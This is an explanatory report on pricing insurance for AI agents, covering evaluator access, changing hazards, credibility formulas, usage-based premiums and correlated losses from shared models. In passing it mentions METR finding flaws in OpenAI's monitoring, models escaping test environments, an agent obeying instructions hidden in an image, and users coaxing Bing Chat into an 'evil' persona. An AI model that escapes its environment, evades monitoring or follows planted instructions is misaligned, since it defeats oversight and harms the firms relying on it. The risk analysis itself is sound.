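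Some evidence from cyber insurance links security to later losses. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared organisations' answers to its security questionnaire with cyber claims. Organisations that applied secure settings across their computers (hardening) were about a sixth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. Organisations that used multi-factor authentication broadly were only about 30% less likely to have one than those that didn't.

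That second figure may understate the benefit of multi-factor authentication because it rests on firms' own answers, which Proeve found unreliable on this point.

Coalition, a cyber insurer, could look at its policyholders' systems directly. Its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* found that policyholders with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to have had a claim in 2023.

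Neither result shows that the control or the device caused the whole difference. A firm that hardens its systems carefully probably also has a better security team, which would help in many other ways. A firm with its own network device may be larger, and larger firms tend to have more claims. This matters less for pricing, because an insurer can charge more based on a warning sign even if it doesn't cause losses. It matters more if the insurer requires every firm to replace the device and expects claims to fall to a fifth of their previous level.

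A comparable study for AI would need claims records as well as test scores. Leung and colleagues found no published claims records, so outsiders can't check whether a good test score has meant fewer claims.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Insurers of the largest developers may soon have a better source than public reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential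 information and ask for delays.

These teams' findings can be very relevant to an underwriter. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot stress test. An insurer could make fixing them a condition of cover without estimating how much each one adds to expected losses.

Their overall verdicts are harder to use. A "low" risk could mean one chance in 100 or one in 100,000, which would change the price of a $2 billion policy a thousandfold. A shared verdict can also leave out disagreements about the details. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning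 threshold.

An insurer would do better to ask for specific facts, such as how many hacking tests the developer ran last quarter, how many models got out of their test environment, and how long staff took to notice. The developer could authorise METR to answer a fixed list of these questions in confidence. But if candid answers raise the premium, the developer has a reason to tell its evaluators less, which could do more harm than an inaccurate price.

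None of this helps much with Fernhill, because the evaluators study a handful of developers and mostly look for catastrophes, while Fernhill's most likely claim is over misquoted fares.

### Who pays the tester

A tester that Fernhill pays wants Fernhill to hire it again, much like the licensed verifiers that Weil criticises. Having the insurer pay would remove that incentive but create others. An insurer may prefer an easy test if it wants to grow quickly, or a harsh one if a bad result could later help it refuse a claim. When an MGA does the testing, its incentives depend on its contract. An MGA typically earns commission on the premiums it brings in, while the carriers behind it pay most of the claims. Carriers could tie part of that commission to later losses.

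Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest that aren't financial. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this isn't enough. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

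The concern is reasonable, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's report is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions. Friendship seems more likely to affect a judgment about whether the risk is "low" than a count of the attacks a monitor missed, so insurers have another reason to ask for counts. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly.

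### A study that could settle it

To find out whether test scores predict claims, several insurers could test each applicant's system just before its policy starts. They would give the score, the model version and the settings to an outside statistician, who would keep them sealed. Before any claims arrived, the statistician would record two predictions of each firm's claims, one based on its revenue and sector, and one based on those plus the test score.

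Insurers must not use the score to set prices or terms during the study. If an insurer made low-scoring firms install refund caps, those firms might have few claims, and the score would seem not to predict losses because the insurer had acted on it. Serious flaws would have to be an exception, since an insurer that finds one and keeps quiet could be sued. The testers would tell the firms that had such flaws, and the statistician would analyse those firms separately.

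After a year, claims staff who had never seen the scores would record each claim and its cause. The statistician would then check whether the low-scoring firms had more claims than their revenue predicted, and whether the predicted number of claims was close to the actual number. If a score passed only the first check, insurers could use it for discounts but would need another way to set the overall price.

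The study would have to be large. At 0.02 claims per policy per year, 5,000 policies produce about 100 claims a year. If the lower-scoring half had twice the claim rate of the other half, the split would be about 67 to 33, which is too wide to attribute to chance. If the lower-scoring half's rate were only a quarter higher, the split would be about 56 to 44, which chance could easily produce. With 500 policies there would be about ten claims, too few to show even a doubling reliably. Counting near misses, such as large wrong refunds that staff caught in time, would add data.

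Cost is the other obstacle. At $20,000 each, 5,000 tests would cost $100 million, more than the $75 million the firms would pay in total at a premium of $15,000 each. The study is affordable only with the cheap automated tests that insurers would need for small customers anyway. At $200 each, those tests would cost $1 million.

Insurers such as Munich Re and Armilla could start by comparing the original assessments in their files with the claims that followed. Those files leave out applicants the insurers turned away, so the worst systems would be missing and the tests would probably look less useful than they are.

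## How to set a price when the hazard keeps changing

A study like that would take more than a year, and by then Fernhill might be running a different model for other kinds of customers. Actuaries call a hazard non-stationary when its frequency or severity changes over time, so that past losses don't reliably predict future ones. An insurer will probably need both to make better use of old claims and to write policies whose price can change.

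### Four changes that can look alike in the claims

The error rate of Fernhill's agent can shift overnight with a new model version or a smaller change to the setup around the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts system prompts, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as part of the configuration that an assessment covers. It also cites earlier research that found substantial differences in behaviour between ChatGPT versions only months apart.

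New uses change the risk even if the software stays the same. If Fernhill sells its agent to a chain of pharmacies, a wrong answer could injure someone instead of costing an airline a refund.

New attacks can make an unchanged system more dangerous. Suppose someone discovers that the agent obeys instructions hidden in a photo of a boarding pass. Fernhill's insurer is now covering a greater risk for the same premium.

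New liability law changes who pays for an agent's mistakes. A court might decide that developers, rather than airlines, owe passengers for misquoted fares. The agent would make no more mistakes than before, but Fernhill's insurer would pay for more of them, possibly including some from before the ruling.

An insurer that sees Fernhill's claims double can't tell from the count which of these happened, or whether Fernhill just handled twice as many tasks. If Fernhill handled more tasks, the price per task is still right, but if a new attack caused the increase, the insurer is probably undercharging every firm with a similar agent. Insurers of power grids have a similar problem. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that both the disruptive weather and the grid's vulnerability change over time.

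### Fewer incidents per use, but perhaps costlier ones

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI incidents are growing as fast as AI use. Their incident index averages four series: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reported content. Their usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on models, which gets double weight.

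By 2025, incidents had risen to 3.77 times their 2023 level and usage to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each data series in turn, then each pair, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, the only remaining incident data came from the two companies, which had published very little for 2023.

This is encouraging, but leaving out one or two series can't correct a bias that most of them share. Trout and colleagues warn that they have only three yearly data points, that the incident index mixes real harms with allegations and prevented misuse, and that businesses have reason to hide their failures. They also suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Better detection by the companies would make it look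 smaller.

The only comparison that takes both numbers from the same company shows much less improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth.

Even if the 80% figure is right, an insurer that charges by revenue could lose money. A firm whose usage and incidents followed the two indices would have had nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, but if its revenue had stayed flat, it would have paid the same premium.

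Incidents may also be getting more expensive. Trout and colleagues point to a progression from Air Canada's invented refund policy to Wolf River's lost contracts to wrongful-death suits, each of which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

A few famous cases are weak evidence about the average cost, though. With nearly four times as many incidents, the most expensive one would probably cost more even if the typical cost hadn't changed. An insurer needs the average because a fivefold rise in it would cancel an 80% fall in frequency. But Trout and colleagues say that public incident databases rarely, if ever, include exact costs.

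### Old claims lag behind and new ones are noisy

Suppose an insurer covers 100 AI agents for three years, which gives it 100 system-years of exposure each year. The true claim rate grows by half each year, from 2 claims per 100 system-years to 3 and then 4.5. In the fourth year, it will be 6.75.

The three-year average is 3.17 claims per 100 agents, which is 53% too low. If each claim costs $400,000, the insurer would expect to pay about $12,700 per agent when the correct figure is $27,000. Using only the latest year gives $18,000, which is still 33% too low.

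Using only the latest year also means relying on fewer claims. If the insurer expects 4.5 claims that year, the actual count would typically be about two higher or lower because of chance, while the three-year average would typically vary by only about one. Chance can even hide the trend. About one time in five, the third year would bring no more claims than the first, although the true rate had more than doubled.

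The better method depends on how much business the insurer has. The table shows each method's typical error, in claims per 100 system-years, from the lag and chance variation combined.

| System-years observed each year | Three-year average | Latest year only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 44 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

A small insurer does better with the three-year average and a large one with the latest year, because more business reduces the noise but not the lag. Even with a million system-years, the three-year average would be 53% too low.

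The insurer may have to set the price without the latest year's claims, because claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who need it, according to Trout and colleagues. An average of only the first two years would be 2.5, which is 63% too low.

An insurer could project the trend forward. Growth of 50% a year would give exactly 6.75 claims next year, but the insurer has to estimate that growth from a handful of claims. It would project about 4.6 claims from yearly counts of 3, 3 and 4, and nearly 15 from counts of 1, 3 and 6. Both sets of counts could easily arise from the same true rates.

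### How much weight a firm's own claims deserve

Fernhill's underwriter has two estimates of its claim rate. Fernhill's own record is relevant but short, while the class average draws on more claims but describes other firms. Credibility theory is the standard way to combine them. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, gives the basic formula, which says that the estimated rate *R* is:

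***R* = *ZX* + (1 − *Z*)*M***

Here *X* is the firm's own claim rate, *M* is the class average, and *Z* is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1.

The best *Z* balances two errors. Fernhill's own record is unreliable because of chance. If *s*² is the variance of claims for one unit of exposure and Fernhill has *w* units, the variance of its observed rate is *s*²/*w*. The class average is unreliable because firms differ. If their true rates have variance *a*, the expected squared error of the blended estimate is:

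***Z*²*s*²/*w* + (1 − *Z*)²*a***

This is smallest when *Zs*²/*w* = (1 − *Z*)*a*, which gives:

***Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *K* = *s*²/*a***

*K* is the amount of exposure at which a firm's own record gets half the weight. It is high when chance explains most of the differences in firms' claims, and low when some firms really are much riskier than others.

Suppose the class averages 3 claims per 100 system-years and firms' true rates typically differ from that average by 2 claims per 100. *K* is then about 75 system-years. If Fernhill has had two claims in 25 system-years, its own rate is 8 per 100, and that rate gets a weight of 25/(25 + 75), or 0.25. The underwriter would price Fernhill at 4.25 claims per 100 system-years.

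The formula assumes that Fernhill's true rate stayed the same over those 25 system-years. If Fernhill changed models after the first 20, perhaps only the last five describe its current system, and the weight should be 5/80, or about 0.06. An underwriter who kept counting the old years would give Fernhill's record more weight every year, even if Fernhill replaced its model every year.

Credibility theory also can't correct an out-of-date class average. If every firm's hazard grows by half each year, *X* and *M* are both too low, and changing *Z* only shifts weight from one to the other.

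Giving older years less weight helps a little. *An Observation-Driven State-Space Model for Claims Size Modeling* (2024) describes a version of credibility theory in which the weight given to past claims can fall exponentially with age. In *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, Morris (2026) used ten years of commercial motor results from 96 US insurers to estimate how quickly that weight should fall. Predictions for the largest insurers were best when based mainly on recent experience, while those for small and mid-sized insurers needed several years of averaging. On two years of data held back for testing, the new method's prediction error was 25% lower than the standard formula's.

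Those results come from lorries and vans between 1998 and 2007, so the fade rates themselves can't be used for AI. A weighted average also can't exceed the highest past claim rate. If past rates were 2, 3 and 4.5 and the true rate is now 6.75, the estimate will be at least a third too low, whatever weights the insurer chooses. The insurer also needs information about what has changed since those claims.

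### A model that allows for software versions

Self-driving cars are the nearest insured product with a similar problem, because a software release can change every car in a fleet. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, extends credibility theory to allow for this. The model treats the number of claims as random, with an average equal to the miles driven times a claim rate. It then builds up the rate like this:

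**log(claim rate) = baseline + driving conditions + city + version + city-version interaction**

The city effect allows for places that are harder to drive in for reasons not captured in the data on driving conditions. The version effect allows each software release to be safer or more dangerous than the last. The interaction allows a release to do well in one city and badly in another. For example, a release trained mostly on Phoenix's streets might do badly in San Francisco. When there is little data for an effect, the model moves its estimate towards zero, much as the credibility formula moves a small firm's rate towards the class average.

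Jang tested this on 648 crashes involving Waymo cars with the driving system engaged, from June 2025 to April 2026. The crash reports don't include mileage, so Jang used Waymo's public totals to estimate it at about 116 million miles.

| Metropolitan area | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
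| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights come from the ordinary credibility formula, which Jang applied to city totals before fitting the fuller model. They imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix's own record gets less than half the weight. Austin has the worst crash rate, but its record is so short that its blended rate is slightly lower than San Francisco's.

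Jang compared models by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model with a single rate for every city scored −133, while four models with city effects scored between −28 and −30, where scores closer to zero are better. Jang describes this as partial pooling beating no pooling, but a single rate for every city is complete pooling. The test therefore shows that cities differ, but not that blending each city's record with the others' beats pricing each city on its own record.

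Jang also trained a model to measure how similar cities are, so that predictions for a new city could use data from similar ones. This didn't improve the predictions. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take data from about twelve cities to show reliably that the learned measure beats a simpler one, even if the learned measure is correct.

The version effect, which would be most useful for AI, is the least convincing part. The data cover only three versions, one of which accounts for about 99% of the records, and there are no public mileage figures for each version. The model therefore can't easily separate a version's crash rate from the number of cars running it.

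The predictions for new cities also look far too low. In the model, Boston is most similar to San Francisco, which had 6.98 crashes per million miles, but the central estimate for Boston is 1.18. This is probably because Jang's formula for a new city omits the version effect. Including the effect for the dominant version would multiply Boston's estimate by about six, to roughly 7.

Crashes aren't insurance claims either. Jang cites a study that found 11 liability claims in 25.3 million Waymo miles, or 0.43 per million. At that rate, 116 million miles would produce about 50 claims, leaving an insurer with much less data to learn from. The model also doesn't estimate what each claim costs.

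### What an insurer of AI agents could borrow

An insurer could use the same structure for AI by replacing cities with uses, such as airline refunds or pharmacy questions, and estimating effects for the use, the model version and their interaction. The interaction matters because a new version might make fewer mistakes with refunds but more with prescriptions. Pooling would let Fernhill's insurer learn about a version from other policyholders that run it, which would be quicker than waiting for Fernhill's own claims.

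Data on AI agents' mistakes is much harder to get than data on self-driving crashes. US regulators require companies to report those crashes, but firms can usually keep an agent's mistakes to themselves. A self-driving company also controls its own software, while firms that share an AI model each set it up differently. AI agents also face attackers, who look for whatever weakness a new version has.

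Insurers also have no agreed unit for measuring how much an AI system is used, as they have the mile for cars. Counting tasks treats a question about baggage the same as a $200 refund. Counting the text a model processes makes a firm look riskier when its model reasons at greater length, even if the extra reasoning prevents mistakes. Revenue is an even cruder measure. Without a common unit, two insurers couldn't combine their claims data even if they wanted to.

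*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a more detailed unit: one monitored task for one customer, with a record of every action the agent took. The insurer would cover only agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because an agent that can do anything doesn't accumulate comparable tasks. This seems like the right direction for Fernhill, whose refunds are fairly similar.

In the paper's simulation, pricing by this unit cut the average error from $17,700 to $569 per task. No closed claims on AI agents exist to check that result against, so the paper calculated the losses from the same rules that its pricing method was built on, which made the test easy. On 5,000 real coding records, the paper's risk score did only modestly better than chance.

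### Contract terms that let the price move

An insurer that can't predict the hazard can write a policy that responds to it. No single term covers all four kinds of change.

| Term | New model version | New uses | New attacks | New liability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-based premium | Only if the data includes the version | Yes, for volume; sometimes for type | No | No |
| Shorter policy | At renewal | At renewal | At renewal | At renewal, for claims not yet covered |
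| Notice of changes | Yes | Yes, if the policy lists permitted uses | No | No |
| Retesting | Yes | Only if the test includes them | Yes, if testers try recent attacks | No |
| Uncertainty loading | Helps pay for it | Helps pay for it | Helps pay for it | Helps pay for it |

Telemetry, meaning automatically collected data on how a customer uses a system, lets insurers base premiums on usage. Lemonade, a US insurer, already does this for cars. It charges Tesla owners half as much for each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software engaged, and gets the mileage directly from Tesla with the owner's permission. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reported that the offer would start in Arizona in January. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) says pay-per-mile customers pay a monthly base rate plus a few cents per mile.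 According to Insurance Times, Lemonade also uses the software version to predict risk.

Fernhill's premium could work the same way, with a $5,000 base and half a cent per task. The premium would be $15,000 for two million tasks and $35,000 for six million, so the insurer would no longer have to guess how much Fernhill will grow.

A flat rate can still misprice different uses. Lemonade cites Tesla data showing that drivers using the software have 63% fewer accidents off the highway but only 14% fewer on the highway. A driver who uses it only on highways still gets half off. Fernhill's insurer could avoid a similar mistake by charging more for handling refunds than for answering questions. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could supply the necessary data, such as the version in use, how often an agent takes high-impact actions, and whether its conversations are drifting from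 customer support into financial advice.

Shorter policies limit how far a price can fall behind the hazard. If the hazard grows steadily by 50% a year, a price that is correct on the first day will be 19% too low over a twelve-month policy but only 5% too low over three months. This works only if the insurer knows the current hazard each time it sets the price, and it has to underwrite Fernhill four times a year. Months may be the wrong measure of a policy's length. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates an AI insurance market and measures contracts in operational updates. Fernhill's policy could end after twelve months or when Fernhill changes its main model for the second time, whichever comes first.

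A short policy protects the insurer from new liability law only if it covers claims made during the policy period. If it covers mistakes made during that period, no matter when someone claims for them, a ruling two years later could still raise the insurer's costs.

Notice of a change is useful only if the insurer knows how to respond. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends that any claim about reliability name the changes that would require a new assessment. That list could start with the changes that Fernhill agreed to report in its disclosure, but it should also include sales to a new industry.

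The insurer then has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Two studies of self-driving cars offer a method. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how to assess a new version of a car, or the same car in a new environment, using partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers cases where an assessor has good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, such as a move from winter to summer driving. Past experience can then support the new safety claim, so the assessor needs less new evidence.

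That assumption is harder to defend for AI models, since a version that is better on average can be worse at handling refunds. The underwriter could compromise by giving old experience partial credit. If Fernhill's 20 system-years on its old model counted for half, its credibility weight would be 0.17, compared with 0.25 at full credit and 0.06 at none.

Quarterly retesting can catch a change that Fernhill didn't notice or report. Trout and colleagues would give the policyholder time to fix any problems, and raise the premium or refuse to renew if the problems remained. The policy should state in advance what result would trigger a new price. Suppose Fernhill's agent normally gives 40 wrong answers in 10,000 test conversations. If 50 wrong answers trigger an increase, an unchanged agent would have about a one-in-four chance of triggering it at least once in four quarterly tests. A trigger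 of 60 would produce a false alarm in about one test in 500, and would still catch a doubling of the error rate almost every time.

Testers need to repeat the same questions to compare one quarter with the next, but they need new questions to catch new attacks. They could use a fixed set of questions for the price trigger and add a changing set of recent attacks. If an attack from the changing set succeeded, the insurer could require a repair before changing the price.

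A loading for uncertainty helps pay for changes that no one detects in time. In *Pricing foreseeable and unforeseeable risks in insurance portfolios*, Ni, Constantinescu and colleagues (2020) model claims as coming from two sources, a familiar one and an unforeseeable one that may turn out not to exist. The insurer sees only the combined claims and updates its view of the second source as claims arrive. The resulting premiums respond more to trends in claims than traditional premiums do.

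In a simplified example, suppose Fernhill's expected loss is $8,000 a year, but the underwriter sees a 20% chance that a new attack or court ruling has tripled it. The average of the two cases, weighted by their chances, is $11,200, so the underwriter adds $3,200 to the $8,000. If Fernhill then has a claim, the chance that its expected loss has tripled rises to about 42%, and the average rises to about $14,700. A year without claims lowers the chance only to about 19%, because most firms have no claims in most years. The 20% is a guess, however, and the underwriter can't use the formula to correct a bad guess until claims arrive.

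### Whether repricing hands the risk back

Fernhill buys insurance partly to know what the year will cost. If its insurer can raise the premium whenever the expected loss rises, Fernhill could reasonably object that it still bears a risk it is paying to transfer.

The objection is only partly right. Fernhill faces the risk of a $400,000 claim and the risk of becoming more expensive to insure. A policy with a variable premium still protects it from the claim. But if the insurer can raise the premium mid-term because of a claim, the insurer could gradually recover what it paid, and the policy would work more like a loan. Repricing triggers should therefore exclude claims, at least until renewal.

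The fairest rule is to raise Fernhill's price before renewal only for changes Fernhill chooses to make. If it triples its refund limit or starts selling to pharmacies, it should pay more immediately, because otherwise it could take extra risks at the insurer's expense. It can also avoid the increase by not making the change. Fernhill can't stop someone from inventing a new attack or a court from changing the law, so the insurer should keep the price fixed until renewal in those cases.

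Fernhill has partial control over some changes. It can't stop its provider from retiring a model or prevent a new attack, but it can choose the replacement model and install a fix for the attack once one exists. The policy could give Fernhill 30 days to test a replacement model or install a fix before the price changes, and cap all such increases at 25% of the annual premium. If the insurer thought the cap too low for the new risk, it would have to wait until renewal to charge more.

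A fixed-price policy costs more because the insurer takes on more risk. With the $3,200 loading, Fernhill's $15,000 premium becomes $18,200. The insurer could offer Fernhill a choice between that and a cheaper policy whose price can rise after new attacks or rulings. Firms that expected to add dangerous uses would gain nothing by choosing the fixed price, because the insurer would charge for those uses under either policy. Fernhill probably knows no more than its insurer about outside events, so adverse selection should be a smaller problem than usual.

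But the insurer has to be able to keep that promise. A new attack could raise the expected loss on every fixed-price policy on the same day, and $3,200 from each firm might not be enough.

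## How to price failures that hit many policyholders at once

An insurer could classify every firm correctly, charge each one its expected loss, and still run out of money if hundreds of them claimed at once. Fernhill and a company that sells a payroll agent would probably belong in different rating classes, but if both rent the same model, one bad update could cause claims from both on the same day.

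### What one shared model does to a portfolio

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are connected.

If the losses are independent, the variance of the number of claims is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is the square root of that, about 3.1 claims or $3.1 million.

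Now suppose 400 of the firms use the same model, and half of each one's risk comes from a failure of that model. The model has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, and if it fails, all 400 firms lose $1 million. Each of them also has a 0.5% chance of a loss for some other reason. The variance becomes:

**(600 × 0.01 × 0.99) + (400 × 0.005 × 0.995) + (400² × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 6 + 2 + 796 = 804**

The last term is so large because the 400 firms lose money together, so the term grows with the square of the number of firms. The standard deviation is now about $28 million.

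European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table assumes investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that capital at risk.

| | Independent losses | 400 firms share a model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $28 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | $19 million | About $400 million |
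| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $390 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $39 million |
| Average price per policy, before other costs | $10,900 | $49,000 |

The expected loss per policy is $10,000 in both columns. The loading for capital rises from $900 to $39,000, although no firm is riskier.

Selling more policies wouldn't solve this. If losses were independent, doubling the insurer's business would reduce the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 22%. With a shared model, the standard deviation would stay at about 283% of the expected loss if the number of firms using that model doubled too.

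The one-in-200-year test can also miss large losses from a shared failure. If the model had a 0.4% chance of failing each year, or once in 250 years, the one-in-200-year loss would drop to about $20 million, even though a failure would still cost $400 million. An insurer should therefore add up the losses each shared failure would cause across its policies, however unlikely that failure seems.

### Three ways for losses to arrive together

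A single point of failure is something many firms depend on, such as a model or a cloud host. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release, and returned on July 1 with new safeguards. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) describes this as the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Every customer lost access at once, however well it ran its own systems. Few firms could have come to depend on the model in three days, so losses were probably small. Withdrawing a model that firms had used for a year could cost much more.

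A common external trigger can affect firms that share no supplier. Trout and colleagues cite US liability insurance in the 1980s, which nearly collapsed partly because legal doctrine shifted in ways insurers hadn't predicted. A ruling on misquoted fares could likewise make Fernhill and Marlow more expensive to insure on the same day, even if they used different models. An attack that worked on every model would have a similar effect, but so far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

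A cascade happens when AI agents react to one another. Suppose an airline's agent cuts fares whenever seats are empty, and a travel agency's agent cancels and rebooks whenever a fare drops. Each cancellation empties a seat, which lowers the fare and prompts more cancellations, even though both agents are doing what their owners asked.

The documented examples are much milder. In early 2023, people coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into adopting an "evil" persona and posted its replies online. Bing then picked up those posts as context for later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. This feedback loop involved only one chatbot, so it is weak evidence about cascades between companies. Trout and colleagues say that no such episode has lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss, but they expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study these failures full-time.

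An insurer can reduce the first kind of risk by covering firms that rely on different suppliers. That would do little to limit losses from a court ruling, and it might not stop a cascade, since agents built on different models can still react to each other.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Published figures on model providers measure different things. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of businesses' use of large language models in mid-2025, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, for a total of 77%. These shares measure use in working products rather than spending. The figures come from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers, and Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

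Trout and colleagues put the same three companies at more than 80% in 2026. They describe this figure in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the business market for model access, and those two shares may differ.

The order changes when providers are ranked by spending. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56% of businesses' spending. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. That overlap is encouraging, but a company might use one provider for its customer-service agent and the other for writing code, with no backup for either.

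Cloud hosting is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), also using Synergy's data, gives 67% for the second quarter of 2026. Some of the increase may come from a different definition, because the three companies' combined share was still 63% at the end of 2025.

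These cloud figures include a lot of computing unrelated to AI. They also treat each company as one unit, though an outage might affect only one region. To estimate its own exposure, an insurer has to count how many of its policyholders would stop working, or start making mistakes, if a particular model or region failed. It can't get that number from any of these market shares.

### Why a failure might hit fewer firms

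In the invented portfolio, the model's failure hits all 400 firms. Trout and colleagues give several reasons why a real failure might hit fewer. Providers run several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower reasoning ones, which tend to fail in different ways. They also say that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready to take over. If backups protected 300 of the 400 firms, the shared failure would cost $100 million instead of $400 million, and the portfolio's standard deviation would fall from $28 million to about $8 million.

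Backups help most when a model stops answering. If it keeps answering but gets fares wrong, nothing obvious would trigger Fernhill's software to switch. A backup can also fail when many firms need it at once, because thousands of them would be moving their traffic to the same few rival providers within minutes. An insurer should give credit for a backup only after a drill in which the firm switches off its main model and keeps working.

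Fast patching is the other main reason for optimism. Asbestos injured people for decades before the claims arrived, whereas AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses. Researchers have also found many of the known flaws before anyone exploited them at scale. But frequent updates give providers more chances to introduce new flaws, and an agent that pays refunds can lose a lot of money in the hours before a patch.

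Trout and colleagues think, based on the evidence so far, that accumulation risk from AI is low or can be managed with exclusions. They expect that to change quickly as businesses depend on the same few providers for more important work.

Switching vendors may not reduce the risk. Suppose the 400 firms all use one help-desk program, and the insurer persuades half of them to switch to a competing one. If both programs run on the same model, its failure still costs $400 million. If they run on different models that fail independently, each failure costs only $200 million. Failures happen twice as often, so the expected loss stays the same, but the insurer needs only about half as much capital.

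The insurer might also depend on the same model. Blier-Wong warns that insurers that reuse the same models end up sharing predictions and providers. A failure could then produce 400 claims on a day when the insurer's own claims software isn't working.

### What the scenario models can and can't supply

A useful catastrophe model estimates how much an event would cost and how often to expect it. Cyber insurers have had such models for years. One described by Carrier Management (2019) estimated the one-in-100-year insured loss from a cyber catastrophe at $14.6 billion and the one-in-200-year loss at more than $16 billion. In its scenario of a long outage at a major cloud provider, 92% of the insured cost came from interrupted business. The dollar totals are too old to use now, but the 92% share suggests that an insurer worried about AI model outages should look first at policies that cover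 lost income.

The AI models are at a much earlier stage. Laux and colleagues work for CyberCube, which sells cyber-risk models. They sort AI losses into six families:

- legal exposure from how a model was built or what it produces
- bad information
- bad automated decisions
- physical harm
- attacks that use or exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain

An insurer can compare each family with its policies to see which ones might pay. This could reveal losses that would hit several lines at once, but the framework has no probabilities or loss figures. Laux and colleagues also concede that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. An outage might delay a firm that drafts emails with Claude by an afternoon, while a firm that runs its bookings on it might lose a week's sales.

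The Lloyd's Market Association survey also asked underwriters about AI loss scenarios, but told them to assume the loss was covered. The answers therefore show how much damage underwriters expect, not whether their policies would pay for it.

The US Treasury's terrorism exercise is more concrete. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. Insurers receive exact coordinates and are told to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. An AI version could specify which model fails, whether it stops or gives wrong answers, and how long the problem lasts.

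Pricing also requires guessing how often the failure will happen. A $400 million failure adds $8 million a year to expected losses if it happens once in 50 years, and $400,000 if it happens once in 1,000 years.

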